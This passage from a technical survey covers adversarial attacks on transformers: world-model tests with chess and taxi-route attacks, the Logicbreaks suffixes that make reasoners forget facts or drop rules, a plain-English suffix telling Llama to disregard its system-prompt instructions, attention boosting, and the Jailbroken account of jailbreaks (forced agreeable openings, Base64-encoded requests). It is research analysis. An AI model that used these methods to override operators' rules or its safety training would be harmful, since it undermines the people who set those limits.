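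Opper and colleagues propose threshold relative attention, which removes every token whose attention score is zero or lower before applying softmax, then measures distance by counting only the remaining tokens. Once the ignores are gone, the latest write is the nearest remaining token, however many ignores came after it. The method addresses both suspected causes. Its perfect scores show that a transformer can learn the task from ordinary strings alone, but they are average-case results on two particular distributions.

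Liu and colleagues also suspect that such failures cause some of the reasoning errors of large language models. They gave several models of up to 20 billion parameters an English version of the task, in which Alice turns a light on or off while Bob eats fruit. Accuracy fell as the text got longer. As they acknowledge, the English wording adds other ways to fail, so the result does not isolate the cause.

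### A bracket classifier with two checks

Exactly how the flip-flop models worked remained largely unknown. Researchers have explained much more of a small transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 brackets as balanced or unbalanced. It has three layers with two attention heads each, and every position can attend to every other.

About 92% of the classifier's 100,000 training strings were random strings of even length, with extra balanced strings added because these are rare. The rest included odd-length strings, the empty string and adversarial strings that had fooled other models. The classifier was 99.99% accurate on random test strings.

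According to the proposed explanation, one head in the first layer gives roughly equal attention to every bracket from its own position to the end of the string. It thereby calculates the share of opening brackets in each ending of the string. The later layers use these shares for the same two checks as the hand-built Dyck-1 network, but from right to left:

- **Count check:** exactly half of the brackets in the whole string are opening brackets.
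- **Dip check:** no ending of the string has more than half opening brackets, so the running balance, read from the right, never dips below zero.

Either check alone is easy to fool:

| String | Share of opening brackets in endings of length 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Count check | Dip check |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | 0, 0, 1/3, 1/2 | Pass | Pass |
| `())(` | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 | Pass | Fail |
| `()))` | 0, 0, 0, 1/4 | Fail | Pass |

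A model that makes only the count check can be fooled by a balanced string followed by `)(` and another balanced string. With `()` on both sides, this gives `())(()`, which the hand-built network rejected. Adding closing brackets to the end of any balanced string fools a model that makes only the dip check.

Random testing would expose either of these shortcuts. Of all strings with 40 brackets, 12.5% pass the count check and exactly as many pass the dip check, but only 0.6% are balanced. A model that made only one check would therefore be wrong on 11.9% of random strings of this length. The trained classifier makes both checks, so an attacker would have to exploit inaccuracies in how it makes them.

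One known inaccuracy is that the first-layer head also gives some attention to brackets before its own position, which distorts the shares. The dip-check head may not react clearly to a string that ends in an opening bracket but has many more closing brackets overall, though the count check still catches such a string. If this stray attention were spread evenly over the earlier brackets, it would provably never change the result of the dip check on a string with equal counts, so the two checks together would still be correct on every string. The real attention weights are less regular, so this proof does not rule out adversarial strings for the trained model.

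### Testing the explanation with causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing tests an explanation by replacing activations with others that should make no difference if the explanation is right. Under the explanation tested here, two heads pass on only the result of the count check, and a third passes on only the result of the dip check. For the balanced string `(())`, the researchers can therefore replace the first two heads' outputs with those from `())(`, which passes the count check, and the third head's output with that from `()))`, which passes the dip check. Neither replacement string is balanced, but the model should still answer "balanced". The researchers replace activations that are irrelevant under the explanation with those from a random string.

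The score is the share of loss recovered. It is 100% if the altered model does as well as the original, and 0% if it does as badly as a model whose outputs have been shuffled among the test strings.

| Explanation tested | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Count check and dip check | 88% | 88% |
| The same, but the count heads also check that the first bracket opens | 93% | 91% |
| A more detailed account of how the model computes both checks | 72% | 82% |
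| Shuffled outputs | 0% | 61% |

The main idea held up fairly well, but the details held up less well. An accuracy of 82% is only about halfway between the accuracy of the shuffled outputs and that of the original model.

The explanation scored 88% even though it left out something the model does. Two of the model's heads respond to whether the first bracket opens, and adding this raised the score to 93%. The simpler explanation scored well because the two versions of the count check usually agree on random strings. Like ordinary accuracy tests, causal scrubbing on random strings can therefore miss differences that matter only on rare inputs. The researchers used only random strings, so their scores do not measure how well the explanation predicts the classifier's behaviour on adversarial ones.

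### Why attention patterns can mislead

Where a model attends may not reveal how it matches brackets. The obvious way to choose the next closing bracket is to attend to the latest bracket still open, as a program would read the top of a stack. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, trained two-layer transformers on strings of fewer than 28 symbols, with two types of bracket nested at most four deep. All the models chose the correct closing bracket at least 97% of the time on strings like those in training, but most did not show the stack-like attention pattern.

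Models that differed only in their random starting weights also attended to quite different places. On one test string, the average difference between two models' attention patterns was 2.27 without position embeddings and 2.20 with them, compared with 2.85 for purely random patterns.

Wen and colleagues prove that a transformer can generate correct bracket strings of any length while attending equally to every token. Its method then depends entirely on the tokens' values, so it cannot be inferred from the attention pattern. A single weight matrix can be equally uninformative, because transformers that behave differently can share it.

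Under certain assumptions about its first layer, a correct model must be balanced, meaning that the contributions of the two brackets in a matched pair cancel out. They have to cancel because a matched pair has no effect on which closing bracket must come later. The proof inserts more and more matched pairs into a string. If each pair leaves even a small remainder, the remainders eventually overwhelm the information about the bracket that is still open.

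An attacker can use the same argument to construct an adversarial string. Suppose an open `[` contributes 1 in favour of `]`, and each completed `()` after it leaves a remainder of 0.02 in favour of `)`. A training string has room for at most 13 such pairs after the `[`, so the remainders total at most 0.26 and the model correctly predicts `]`. After 51 pairs they total 1.02 and the model predicts `)`, although the rules still require `]`. The string is only two levels deep, and every part of it follows the grammar.

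Wen and colleagues tested their models on strings of 400 to 500 symbols, and accuracy was far from perfect. Models with larger imbalances tended to do worse. They also trained models with a penalty for changing the output when matched pairs are placed in front of a string. The penalty reduced the imbalance and improved accuracy on long strings.

### Testing whether a model keeps track of the state

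A next-token predictor can nearly always output a valid symbol without tracking the current state. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example, in which two players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows until it is full. A model that gives each column a probability of 1/7 regardless of previous moves predicts a valid move in more than 99% of states, because columns are rarely full.

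The same problem arises with brackets nested up to ten deep, where either an opening or a closing bracket can follow both `((` and `(((`. Testing only the next symbol therefore cannot show whether a model confuses the two prefixes. Testing the continuation `)))` can, because it is valid after `(((` but not after `((`.

The Myhill-Nerode boundary from one state to another is the set of continuations that are valid from the first state and invalid from the second, but become valid from both if the last symbol is removed. Here `)))` and `())))` are on the boundary, but `)))(` is not, because its first three symbols already separate the states. The name comes from a 1950s theorem that any two states of a minimal DFA have different sets of valid continuations.

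Vafa and colleagues use this idea in two tests:

- **Compression:** two prefixes that lead to the same state, such as `(` and `()(`, should allow the same continuations. The score is the share of pairs for which the model shows no difference.
- **Distinction:** two prefixes that lead to different states, such as `((` and `(((`, should allow different continuations. Recall is the share of the true boundary that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of the model's own boundary that is genuine.

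A language model gives every token some probability, so the tests need a threshold. Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as allowed if the model gives each of its tokens a probability above 1%.

They applied the tests to transformers trained on directions between points in Manhattan, based on real taxi journeys. Each sequence names a start and a destination and then lists moves such as "north" or "east". The street map has 4,580 intersections. A state consists of the current intersection and the destination, so the automaton has about 21 million states. One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with randomly altered distances, and a third from random walks:

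| Training routes | Valid next move | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, altered distances | 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The 100% figures are rounded, as no model was perfect. By the usual measure the models look equally good, and the first model also found the shortest route 97% of the time. But all of them often treated two ways of reaching the same state as if they led to different states.

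Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each model's routes. Even the random-walk model's map had streets running in impossible directions. When they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so occasional random errors alone do not explain the model's mistakes.

### Detours

To see whether this matters in practice, Vafa and colleagues interrupted the models on their way. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's move with another valid one. A random detour used any valid move, and an adversarial detour used the valid move that the model ranked lowest. The destination always remained reachable. This table gives the share of routes that stayed valid to the end:

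| Training routes and type of detour | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest, random | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest, adversarial | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Altered distances, random | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Altered distances, adversarial | 96% | 64% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks, random | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |
| Random walks, adversarial | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% |

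Shortest routes in the training data average about 38 moves. With a 1% chance of a detour at each move, roughly a third of routes that long contain at least one detour. The share of valid routes also fell by about a third, so one unexpected turn was usually enough to make the model fail.

Every detour was a legal move, so these failures fall within the strictest search space, which allows only strings in the grammar. But even the adversarial detours did not come from an optimised search. They used the model's least likely move, which gives it unfamiliar input, without checking whether an error would follow. At low rates, they did little more damage than random detours.

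The same tests distinguished two Othello models that had looked equally good on earlier measures. The model trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression, and at most 5% of its games stayed valid when 10% of its moves were replaced. The model trained on synthetic games scored 0.98, and at least 96% of its games stayed valid at every replacement rate tested.

### Whether more data removes the failures

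In all these languages, the training strings rarely required the models to learn the exact rule. Flip-flop training strings rarely had a read far from its write, and models trained on shortest routes never had to recover from a wrong turn. More data of the same kind does not fix this. For flip-flops, it even increased errors on dense strings, whereas adding rare strings to the training set removed every detectable error in some runs.

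The taxi results are less clear-cut because the random-walk dataset was also the largest, with 91 million sequences compared with 2.9 million shortest routes. But size alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The model trained on altered distances had 31 million sequences and as many parameters as the random-walk model, but it handled detours no better than the much smaller model trained on the 2.9 million shortest routes.

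A chess experiment from February 2026 separates the amount of data from its type and includes a real attack. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained transformers with 86 million parameters on random legal games. An attacker then played White against each model and won if the model replied with an illegal move. Here are the success rates for models trained in the usual way, by next-token prediction:

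| How the attacker chooses a legal move | 500,000 games | 2 million games | 10 million games |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's favourite | 41.9% | 40.8% | 17.2% |
| At random | 95.4% | 85.4% | 67.3% |
| The model's least likely, as in adversarial detours | 94.6% | 84.1% | 51.6% |
| The one that makes an illegal reply most likely | 99.6% | 99.9% | 97.2% |

The attack in the last row tries each legal move and checks the probabilities of the model's possible replies. It then plays the move that gives some illegal reply the highest probability. It needs no gradients and looks only one move ahead.

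With 20 times more data, the model failed much less often against the three attackers that did not aim for an error, but the success rate of the attacker that did fell by only 2.4 percentage points. Adversarial detours were weaker than random moves at this point, so the taxi results probably understate what a targeted attack could do.

Random games are not always the better training data. A model trained on 16 million human games made an illegal move in only 10.7% of games against the random attacker, perhaps because it could often checkmate such a weak opponent before making a mistake. Balogh and Jelasity also tried training models on different collections of games and teaching them all the legal moves in each position, or the positions of the pieces. Some combinations helped considerably, but the attacks forced illegal moves from all 24 models.

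## Attacks on rule-following in propositional logic

Bracket languages and chess have fixed rules, which a model must learn from its training data. In other tasks, the rules are part of the input, as when a company instructs its chatbot to decline certain topics. An attacker then tries to make the model break one of those rules.

Transformers can learn to apply stated rules. In *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) trained models on facts and rules written in simple English, and the models reached 99% accuracy on questions about what follows from them. *Logically Consistent Adversarial Attacks for Soft Theorem Provers* (2022) used another model to generate inputs that make such reasoners fail.

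In *Logicbreaks*, Xue, Khare and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause of rule-following failures in how attention is computed. They set a transformer's weights by hand so that it applies rules correctly, derived attacks from those weights, and tested whether similar attacks work on trained models. The first version of the paper appeared in June 2024, so the language models they tested are far behind current ones.

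### Rules, facts and forward chaining

A Horn rule has the form "if P and Q, then R", with any number of premises joined by "and". The running example comes from the video game Minecraft, in which players craft items from other items. A stands for having a sheep, B for wool, C for string, D for a log, E for a stick and F for a fishing rod. The rules are A → B, B → C, D → E and C ∧ E → F, where ∧ means "and". The player starts with the facts A and D.

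Forward chaining finds everything that follows. At each step, it adds the conclusion of every rule whose premises all hold, and it stops when nothing new appears:

`{A, D} ⇒ {A, B, D, E} ⇒ {A, B, C, D, E} ⇒ {A, B, C, D, E, F}`

Each set is called a proof state. (One caption in the paper has A → C in place of B → C, which makes C appear in the first step and F in the second.) Forward chaining serves the same purpose as a membership oracle for a formal language, since it always determines the correct next state.

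Xue and colleagues define three properties of a sequence of proof states:

- **Monotone:** no proposition ever disappears.
- **Maximal:** if all of a rule's premises hold, its conclusion holds in the next state.
- **Sound:** every new proposition is the conclusion of a rule whose premises held in the previous state.

A sequence is monotone, maximal and sound exactly when forward chaining produces it. Soundness means that the next state contains nothing beyond the result of forward chaining, while monotonicity and maximality together mean that it contains everything in that result. Any wrong step therefore breaks at least one of the three properties.

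### One step of inference in one attention head

The hand-built transformer has one layer and one attention head. For n propositions, it represents each rule as a vector of 2n numbers. The first n mark the premises and the last n mark the conclusion. For n = 6, the rule C ∧ E → F becomes `001010 000001`. The model encodes the current state as a rule without premises, so the facts A and D become `000000 100100`. This row comes last in the input. Each pass carries out one step of forward chaining, after which the model appends the new state as another row.

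A pass has three stages:

1. **Score.** The attention score of each row is −λ times the number of its premises that are missing from the current state, where λ is a large constant. A row whose premises all hold scores 0.
2. **Add.** Softmax divides nearly all the attention equally among the k rows that score 0. Each of them contributes its conclusion multiplied by μ/k, where μ is another constant, and the layer adds these contributions to the current state.
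3. **Clamp.** The feed-forward layer turns every total of 1/3 or less into 0 and every total of 2/3 or more into 1.

With λ = 20 and μ = 6, three rows score 0 at the start: A → B, D → E and the row of facts. Each contributes twice its conclusion. B and E therefore get 2, while A and D get 1 from the current state and 2 from the row of facts. C and F get practically nothing. After clamping, the new state is {A, B, D, E}, which is correct.

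Xue and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist for any maximum input length. The weights must depend on that length because each row's contribution, μ/k, shrinks as more rows apply, an effect called attention dilution. In the example, 16 extra copies of the row of facts would raise k to 19 and lower the total for B to 0.32. The model would then fail to derive B, although the added rows are all true.

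### Three suffixes that break the reasoner

In logic, a proposition holds if at least one applicable rule supports it, and additional supporting rules change nothing. The transformer approximates this "or" with a sum. This works when every contribution is positive, but a negative number in the input can cancel a correct conclusion.

Let Φ be the vector of facts, δ the facts to delete, (α, β) the premises and conclusion of a rule to suppress, s* the state that the attacker wants, and κ a large enough positive number. The three adversarial suffixes are:

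$$\Delta_{\text{amnesia}} = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & -\kappa\delta \\ 0 & \Phi \end{bmatrix} \qquad \Delta_{\text{suppression}} = \begin{bmatrix} \alpha & -\beta \\ 0 & \Phi \end{bmatrix} \qquad \Delta_{\text{coercion}} = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & \kappa(2s^* - 1) \\ 0 & \Phi \end{bmatrix}$$

The top row causes the error, and the bottom row repeats the facts because the model reads the current state from the last row of its input.

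A fact amnesia attack on A with κ = 3 adds the top row `000000 −3 0 0 0 0 0`. This row has no premises, so it always applies. Together with the repeated facts, it raises k from three to five, and each row now contributes 6/5 = 1.2 times its conclusion. The total for A is 1 from the current state plus 1.2 × (1 + 1 − 3), or −0.2. The clamp raises this to 0, so A disappears. With κ = 2, the total would be exactly 1 and A would survive. The attack works only if κ is at least 2.56.

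Here are the totals for all three attacks, with rule suppression aimed at D → E and state coercion aimed at the state {F}:

| Suffix | A | B | C | D | E | F | State after clamping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | {A, B, D, E} |
| Fact amnesia | −0.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 3.4 | 1.2 | 0 | {B, D, E} |
| Rule suppression | 3.4 | 1.2 | 0 | 3.4 | 0 | 0 | {A, B, D} |
| State coercion | −0.2 | −2.4 | −3.6 | −0.2 | −2.4 | 3.6 | {F} |

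Fact amnesia breaks monotonicity. It does limited damage here because B is already in the new state, and the model still derives C and F. Rule suppression breaks maximality and does more harm because, without E, the rule C ∧ E → F can never apply, so the model doesn't derive the fishing rod, F, either. This attack doesn't need a large number because the real and adversarial conclusions cancel exactly. If a second applicable rule also led to E, one cancelling row would not be enough. The coerced state {F} breaks all three properties.

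### Why the attacks need negative numbers

If the attacker may append only ordinary rules and facts, made of zeros and ones, the hand-built reasoner draws the correct conclusions from the longer list, provided the list stays within the reasoner's maximum length. Adding rules in Horn logic never removes a conclusion, so no ordinary suffix within that length can cause fact amnesia or rule suppression.

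An ordinary suffix can make the model derive F by stating F as a fact. F then follows from the full input, so an oracle that was also given the suffix would accept the result. Xue and colleagues, however, judge correctness by the original rules and facts alone.

Their theorem thus describes an embedding-space attack. They acknowledge this and assume, for the sake of the theory, that some real tokens may act as negative values. If no token does, nobody can carry out the attack by typing text.

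### Drawing attention away from a rule

The suppression suffix above leaves the target rule with as much attention as the row that cancels it. A second theorem shows how an attacker could reduce the attention itself. If s is the current state, a rule's attention score in a general one-head model has the form

$$\alpha^\top M s + \beta^\top N s$$

where M and N are n × n blocks of the learned weights. M links premises to the current state, and N links conclusions to it. The attention suppression theorem assumes that M is invertible. Then for every rule (α, β) there is an adversarial row (α′, −β) that has a higher score than the rule in every state with at least one true proposition.

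One such row comes from solving the following equation for α′, with any c > 0:

$$(\alpha' - \alpha)^\top M = 2\beta^\top N + c\,\mathbf{1}^\top$$

Substituting α′ shows that the adversarial row's score exceeds the target's by c times the number of true propositions, so the target receives less attention. If ten rows each have 10% of the attention and an adversarial row is added with a score 3 higher, it receives 67% and each of the others receives 3.3%.

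Xue and colleagues consider the assumption mild because trained weight matrices are rarely exactly singular. But if M is nearly singular, α′ may need enormous entries, which layer normalisation would shrink. The theorem also compares the new row only with its target. In the numerical example, the nine other rows lose as much attention as the target, so a precise attack would have to protect them.

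### Attacks on trained reasoners

To test whether training leads to the same weakness, Xue and colleagues trained models of the theoretical size, using the GPT-2 design reduced to one layer and one head, with layer normalisation but no position embeddings. Models with embeddings of at least 2n numbers reliably learned three steps of inference, while those with smaller embeddings did so less reliably.

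Every training problem had 32 rules. Six of them formed a fixed pattern, with randomly chosen propositions in the roles of A to G. Three of these rules derived B, C and D from A alone. The other three derived E from B and C, F from C and D, and G from E and F.

The only starting fact was A. The other 26 rules were random, but each had a premise that never became true. The fact amnesia attack tried to delete A, the rule suppression attack targeted C ∧ D → F, and the state coercion attack aimed to produce a random state. An attack counted as a success only if the next three states all matched the attacker's prediction exactly.

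The suffixes failed in their original form because layer normalisation shrank their large entries. Repeating the top row many times solved this for fact amnesia and rule suppression, which then had high success rates. State coercion failed even with repetition. Adding more copies made the model's outputs for different inputs more alike, so the suffix was reducing the input's influence without producing the chosen state.

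Xue and colleagues then let gradient descent find the suffixes, again as free vectors. Two rows were enough:

| Propositions (n) | Fact amnesia ASR | Rule suppression ASR | State coercion ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| 32 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 48 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 |

The failure of the hand-derived coercion suffix was therefore a weakness of that suffix and no evidence of robustness.

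The optimised suffixes also matched the theory in some respects. In suffixes for fact amnesia, the entries for the targeted facts were on average about five to eight times as large as the others. Rule suppression lowered the attention on the target rule from 0.25–0.29 to 0.13–0.18. Gradient descent thus produced attention suppression without being explicitly set up to do so, though the target rule kept more than half of its attention. The drop may have worked together with cancellation.

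Xue and colleagues concede that these models may not have learned forward chaining in general. Since the six useful rules always form the same pattern, a model could exploit that pattern and still score well. Random logic problems contain many such clues. Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, examined a common way of generating these problems and found a correlation of 0.43 between how often the queried proposition occurs and whether it is provable. Adding pairs of nearly identical problems with opposite answers reduced the correlation to 0.08.

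Vompa and Tammet trained eight-layer models on the corrected data. With enough layers, models that answered immediately did almost as well as models that first wrote out their steps, but only those that wrote out their steps worked on proofs deeper than the ones in training. Vompa and Tammet did not attack their models, so nobody knows whether removing the shortcuts also makes the suffixes less effective.

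### GCG attacks on crafting recipes

Attacking a model is harder when the prompts are made of real tokens. Xue and colleagues fine-tuned the full 12-layer GPT-2 on Minecraft recipes written in English. The model had to list every craftable item and what it was made from, then state that nothing else was possible. They made three datasets, in which the longest derivations took one, three or five steps, and trained a separate model on each. All three models were more than 85% accurate on ordinary prompts.

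They then searched for suffixes with GCG, the gradient-guided token search, for up to 250 rounds of 128 candidates each. They tried to make the model:

- skip the step that creates an intermediate item (fact amnesia)
- ignore one recipe and everything that depends on it (rule suppression)
- begin its answer by deriving gray dye from string, which is not a real recipe (state coercion)

The first two attacks had to leave the rest of the answer correct. Xue and colleagues also report a looser suppression rate, which counts any answer that omits the targeted steps, whatever else it contains. There were 100 attacks of each kind:

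| Longest derivation | Fact amnesia: ASR | Fact amnesia: omission only | Rule suppression: ASR | Rule suppression: omission only | State coercion: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | – | – | 29% | 46% | 100% |
| 3 steps | 14% | 37% | 23% | 33% | 100% |
| 5 steps | 21% | 45% | 11% | 21% | 100% |

(One-step derivations have no intermediate item to forget.)

State coercion was the hardest attack on the small reasoners and the easiest on GPT-2, but the two tests measured very different things. On the small reasoners, the attacker had to control every proposition in three successive states. On GPT-2, it had to make the model output one fixed sentence, which is what GCG optimises for. Each coercion suffix also had to work on only one prompt, while GCG optimised each suffix for the other two attacks on five prompts together. When a coercion suffix failed, the researchers lengthened it and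 tried again.

Precise omissions were much harder to cause. Even by the looser measure, the attacks failed more than half the time. Some of the omissions may also have been ordinary mistakes, since the models made errors even without a suffix. On the other hand, a search of at most 32,000 candidates is small by GCG's usual standards, so the true vulnerability could be considerably higher.

### Whether the suffixes match the theory

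The theory predicts that a suffix will contain large entries for the propositions it targets. Xue and colleagues took target words to be the textual equivalent and counted how many of them appeared in GCG's successful suffixes. They then replaced those words with "and" and ran the attacks again:

| Attack | Longest derivation | Target tokens found in the suffix | ASR after replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
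| Fact amnesia | 3 steps | 67% | 25% |
| Fact amnesia | 5 steps | 66% | 22% |
| State coercion | 1 step | 56% | 2% |
| State coercion | 3 steps | 53% | 10% |
| State coercion | 5 steps | 57% | 5% |

The replaced words mattered to the attacks. Xue and colleagues argue that a random search would be unlikely to find so many of them among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. But they restricted the search to tokens from the Minecraft dataset, which makes finding that many less surprising.

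Another, simpler explanation is that language models tend to repeat words from their prompts. Putting "string", "gray" and "dye" in the suffix should therefore make a sentence with those words more likely, whatever happens to the proof state. The match with the theory is even weaker for fact amnesia, because the theoretical suffix contains a large *negative* entry for the forgotten fact, and nothing indicates that the word "wool" acts as such an entry. A useful control would have been to replace the same number of other tokens, because any change to an optimised suffix might stop it from working.

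Attention on the suppressed recipe fell sharply in successful attacks. The drop was largest in the middle layers, shown here without and with the suffix:

| Longest derivation | Layer 6 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.95 → 0.30 | 0.91 → 0.25 | 0.95 → 0.32 |
| 3 steps | 1.00 → 0.29 | 0.91 → 0.25 | 0.95 → 0.18 |
| 5 steps | 0.88 → 0.08 | 0.78 → 0.07 | 0.97 → 0.08 |

Attention to the recipe falls, as the attention suppression theorem predicts, but this could be either a cause or a result of the model omitting the recipe. Each figure is the highest attention that any head gives to the recipe at any point while the model writes its answer. Without an attack, the model writes a sentence applying the recipe and presumably attends to the recipe as it does so. In a successful attack, it never writes that sentence, so the peak would be missing whatever caused the omission. Artificially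 restoring the lost attention and checking whether the model then applies the recipe would show whether the loss causes the omission.

Xue and colleagues also tested GPT-2's internal vectors. Simple linear classifiers could identify the craftable items from these vectors, which supports the theory's use of zeros and ones. Under attack, the classifiers tended to recover the attacker's false state instead. This test has a similar problem, because the vectors came from the end of the model's answer, after it had already written the false conclusions.

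### Fifteen examples on Llama

The largest models in the study were Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which the researchers did not fine-tune. They wrote 15 questions, five each about sweet potatoes, cats and snow. In each case, the system prompt told the model to answer any question on that topic with a fixed sentence declining to discuss it. The researchers chose harmless topics to keep the effects of safety training out of the test.

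The researchers tried GCG on five of the examples and found no working suffix for four of them. They then wrote a suffix by hand, which told the model in plain English to disregard the earlier instructions and answer the question, and it worked on every example.

With this suffix, attention on the suppressed rule fell in all 32 layers of Llama-3, from an average of 0.58 to 0.29. In Llama-2, the average fell from 0.66 to 0.46. A harmless sentence of the same length would also draw some attention away from the rule, so part of the drop may not be due to the attack.

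The success of the handwritten suffix only weakly supports the theory, because that suffix contradicts the rule in ordinary language, whereas the theoretical suffixes cancel a rule with numbers that may not correspond to any words. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) examines how optimised suffixes capture attention in other chatbots.

Xue and colleagues call the connection between their theory and large models only correlational and warn against drawing firm conclusions from it. One-layer models may lack behaviour that appears in deeper models, and Horn logic cannot directly express rules with "for all" or "there exists".

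### Causal evidence from larger models

Later and concurrent work has tested parts of this account by intervening inside larger models. *A Implies B* (2024) gave Mistral and Gemma models short problems with two rules, three facts and a question about one conclusion. It then replaced the outputs of individual attention heads with outputs from a slightly different problem and recorded which replacements changed the answer.

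In Gemma-2-9B, a set of 13 attention heads accounted for 94% of the model's preference for the right answer. Some find the rule the question is about, and one of these gives over 85% of its attention to that rule's conclusion. Others pass the rule on, look up the relevant facts and choose the answer. Without the rule-finding heads, the rest of the set no longer produced the right answer.

An attack that shifted these heads' attention away from the rule should therefore stop the model from applying it, though *A Implies B* did not test any attacks. The paper also gives a reason for caution about small models. Three-layer transformers trained on the same problems solved them almost perfectly, but unlike the large models, they began computing an answer before reaching the question and combined steps that the large models keep separate.

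In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) found a similar order of processing in four models from the Qwen3, Llama-3.1 and Mistral families. Facts matter mostly in early layers, rules in middle layers and the question in late layers. They analysed only problems the models solved, so their results don't explain how a model fails.

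*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) studies failures by giving five models of 4 to 32 billion parameters a customer-service role and 300 queries, many designed to make them abandon the role. In Qwen3-4B, early layers contained enough information to detect an attack. But interventions before layer 19 almost never changed whether the model complied, and their effect peaked at layer 24. Detecting an attack and giving in to it are thus separate processes in this model, so low attention to a rule in an early layer may have little to do with the final decision.

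### Strengthening the rules

If a suffix works by outweighing the rules, giving the rules more weight should make it less effective. Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, a follow-up that shares two authors with *Logicbreaks*. Their method adds a constant B to the attention score of every instruction token, which multiplies that token's unnormalised weight by e^B.

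They prove that a suffix then needs larger numbers. Suppose m instruction rules and k other rows apply. Leaving out a small error term, a fact amnesia attack can succeed only if

$$\kappa \;\ge\; \frac{2}{3} \cdot \frac{m e^{B} + k}{\mu}$$

In the Minecraft example, let the four recipes be the instructions. Two of them apply at the first step, along with three other rows: the facts, their copy and the adversarial row. With B = 2.5, each applicable recipe counts 12.2 times as much as before, and the contribution of every other row falls from 1.2 to 0.22. The attack with κ = 3 now leaves A with a total of 0.78, so A survives. The attacker needs κ to be about 5.0 instead of 2.56. (Both figures are above the general bound because the two copies of the facts also support A.)

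The boost can also suppress harmless input. In this example, the conclusion of an ordinary rule in the user's message would get a total of only about 0.23, which the clamp would turn into 0. The model would follow its instructions but ignore part of the user's message. Guardieiro and colleagues prove that benign rules still work if B is small enough.

They repeated the *Logicbreaks* attacks on a trained one-layer reasoner. As B increased, fact amnesia and rule suppression required more copies of the suffix, as predicted. Accuracy without an attack fell only from 99.6% at B = 0 to 99.3% at B = 2.5. Because this experiment intervenes on attention, it supports the causal account for small models better than the original measurements did. However, enough copies of the suffix could still overcome the boost.

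On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they measured how well the boost made the model follow instructions, without optimised suffixes:

| Type of task | Instruction only | Instruction with boost |
|---|---|---|
| Adopting a persona | 86% | 93% |
| Expressing an emotion | 69% | 88% |
| Answering questions | 63% | 63% |
| Avoiding toxic language | 64% | 62% |
| Jailbreaking | 0% | 59% |

In the jailbreaking tasks, success means the model answers requests it would normally refuse. The boost therefore strengthens whatever instruction it is applied to, including one that works against the model's safety training. *Logicbreaks* covers only rules stated in the prompt, so its theorems do not apply to refusals learned in training.

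## Attacks on safety training simulated with a grammar

Chatbots learn in training to refuse some requests, even when no rule in the prompt forbids them. Developers first train a language model on huge amounts of text, then teach it to follow instructions, then use safety fine-tuning to teach it which instructions to refuse. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to follow an instruction it was trained to refuse.

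In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) reproduced all three stages of training in a small transformer whose instructions are strings from a grammar. This let them choose exactly what the safety training covered and compare the model's weights immediately before and after it. They based most of their attacks on an earlier theory of why jailbreaks work.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

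The theory comes from Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*. They trace jailbreaks to two weaknesses of safety training.

Competing objectives arise because developers train one model to predict text, follow instructions and avoid harm. An attacker can write a prompt that puts these goals in conflict, for example by asking the model to begin its reply with an enthusiastic agreement. That request is harmless in itself, so instruction training makes the model more likely to obey it. After such an opening, a refusal is a very unlikely continuation. When Wei and colleagues replaced the agreement with "Hello!", the attack stopped working on GPT-4.

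Mismatched generalisation arises because safety training uses a smaller and less varied dataset than pretraining, so a model can have skills that its safety training never covered. For example, GPT-4 had learned to read Base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits, and it carried out encoded requests of a kind its developers had trained it to refuse.

Attacks built on these two ideas succeeded on more than 96% of test prompts for the leading models of early 2023. But Wei and colleagues had only chat access to those models, so they could not check what happened inside them. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls their theory a prominent hypothesis about causes that remain poorly understood, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) uses mismatched generalisation to explain why combining several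 attacks might defeat a model that resists each one alone.

### Instructions made from a grammar

Jain and colleagues treat an instruction as an operator applied to an operand. In "design a bicycle", the operator is "design" and the operand is "bicycle". An instruction's safety depends on the pair, since a verb that is harmless with one noun can be harmful with another.

In their artificial world, the operand is a string of 15 to 25 text tokens sampled from a probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG). The operators are task tokens, each of which stands for a one-to-one mapping from text tokens to text tokens. An input consists of two task tokens and a text, and the model must apply both mappings to every token of the text T:

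$$O = f_1(f_2(T))$$

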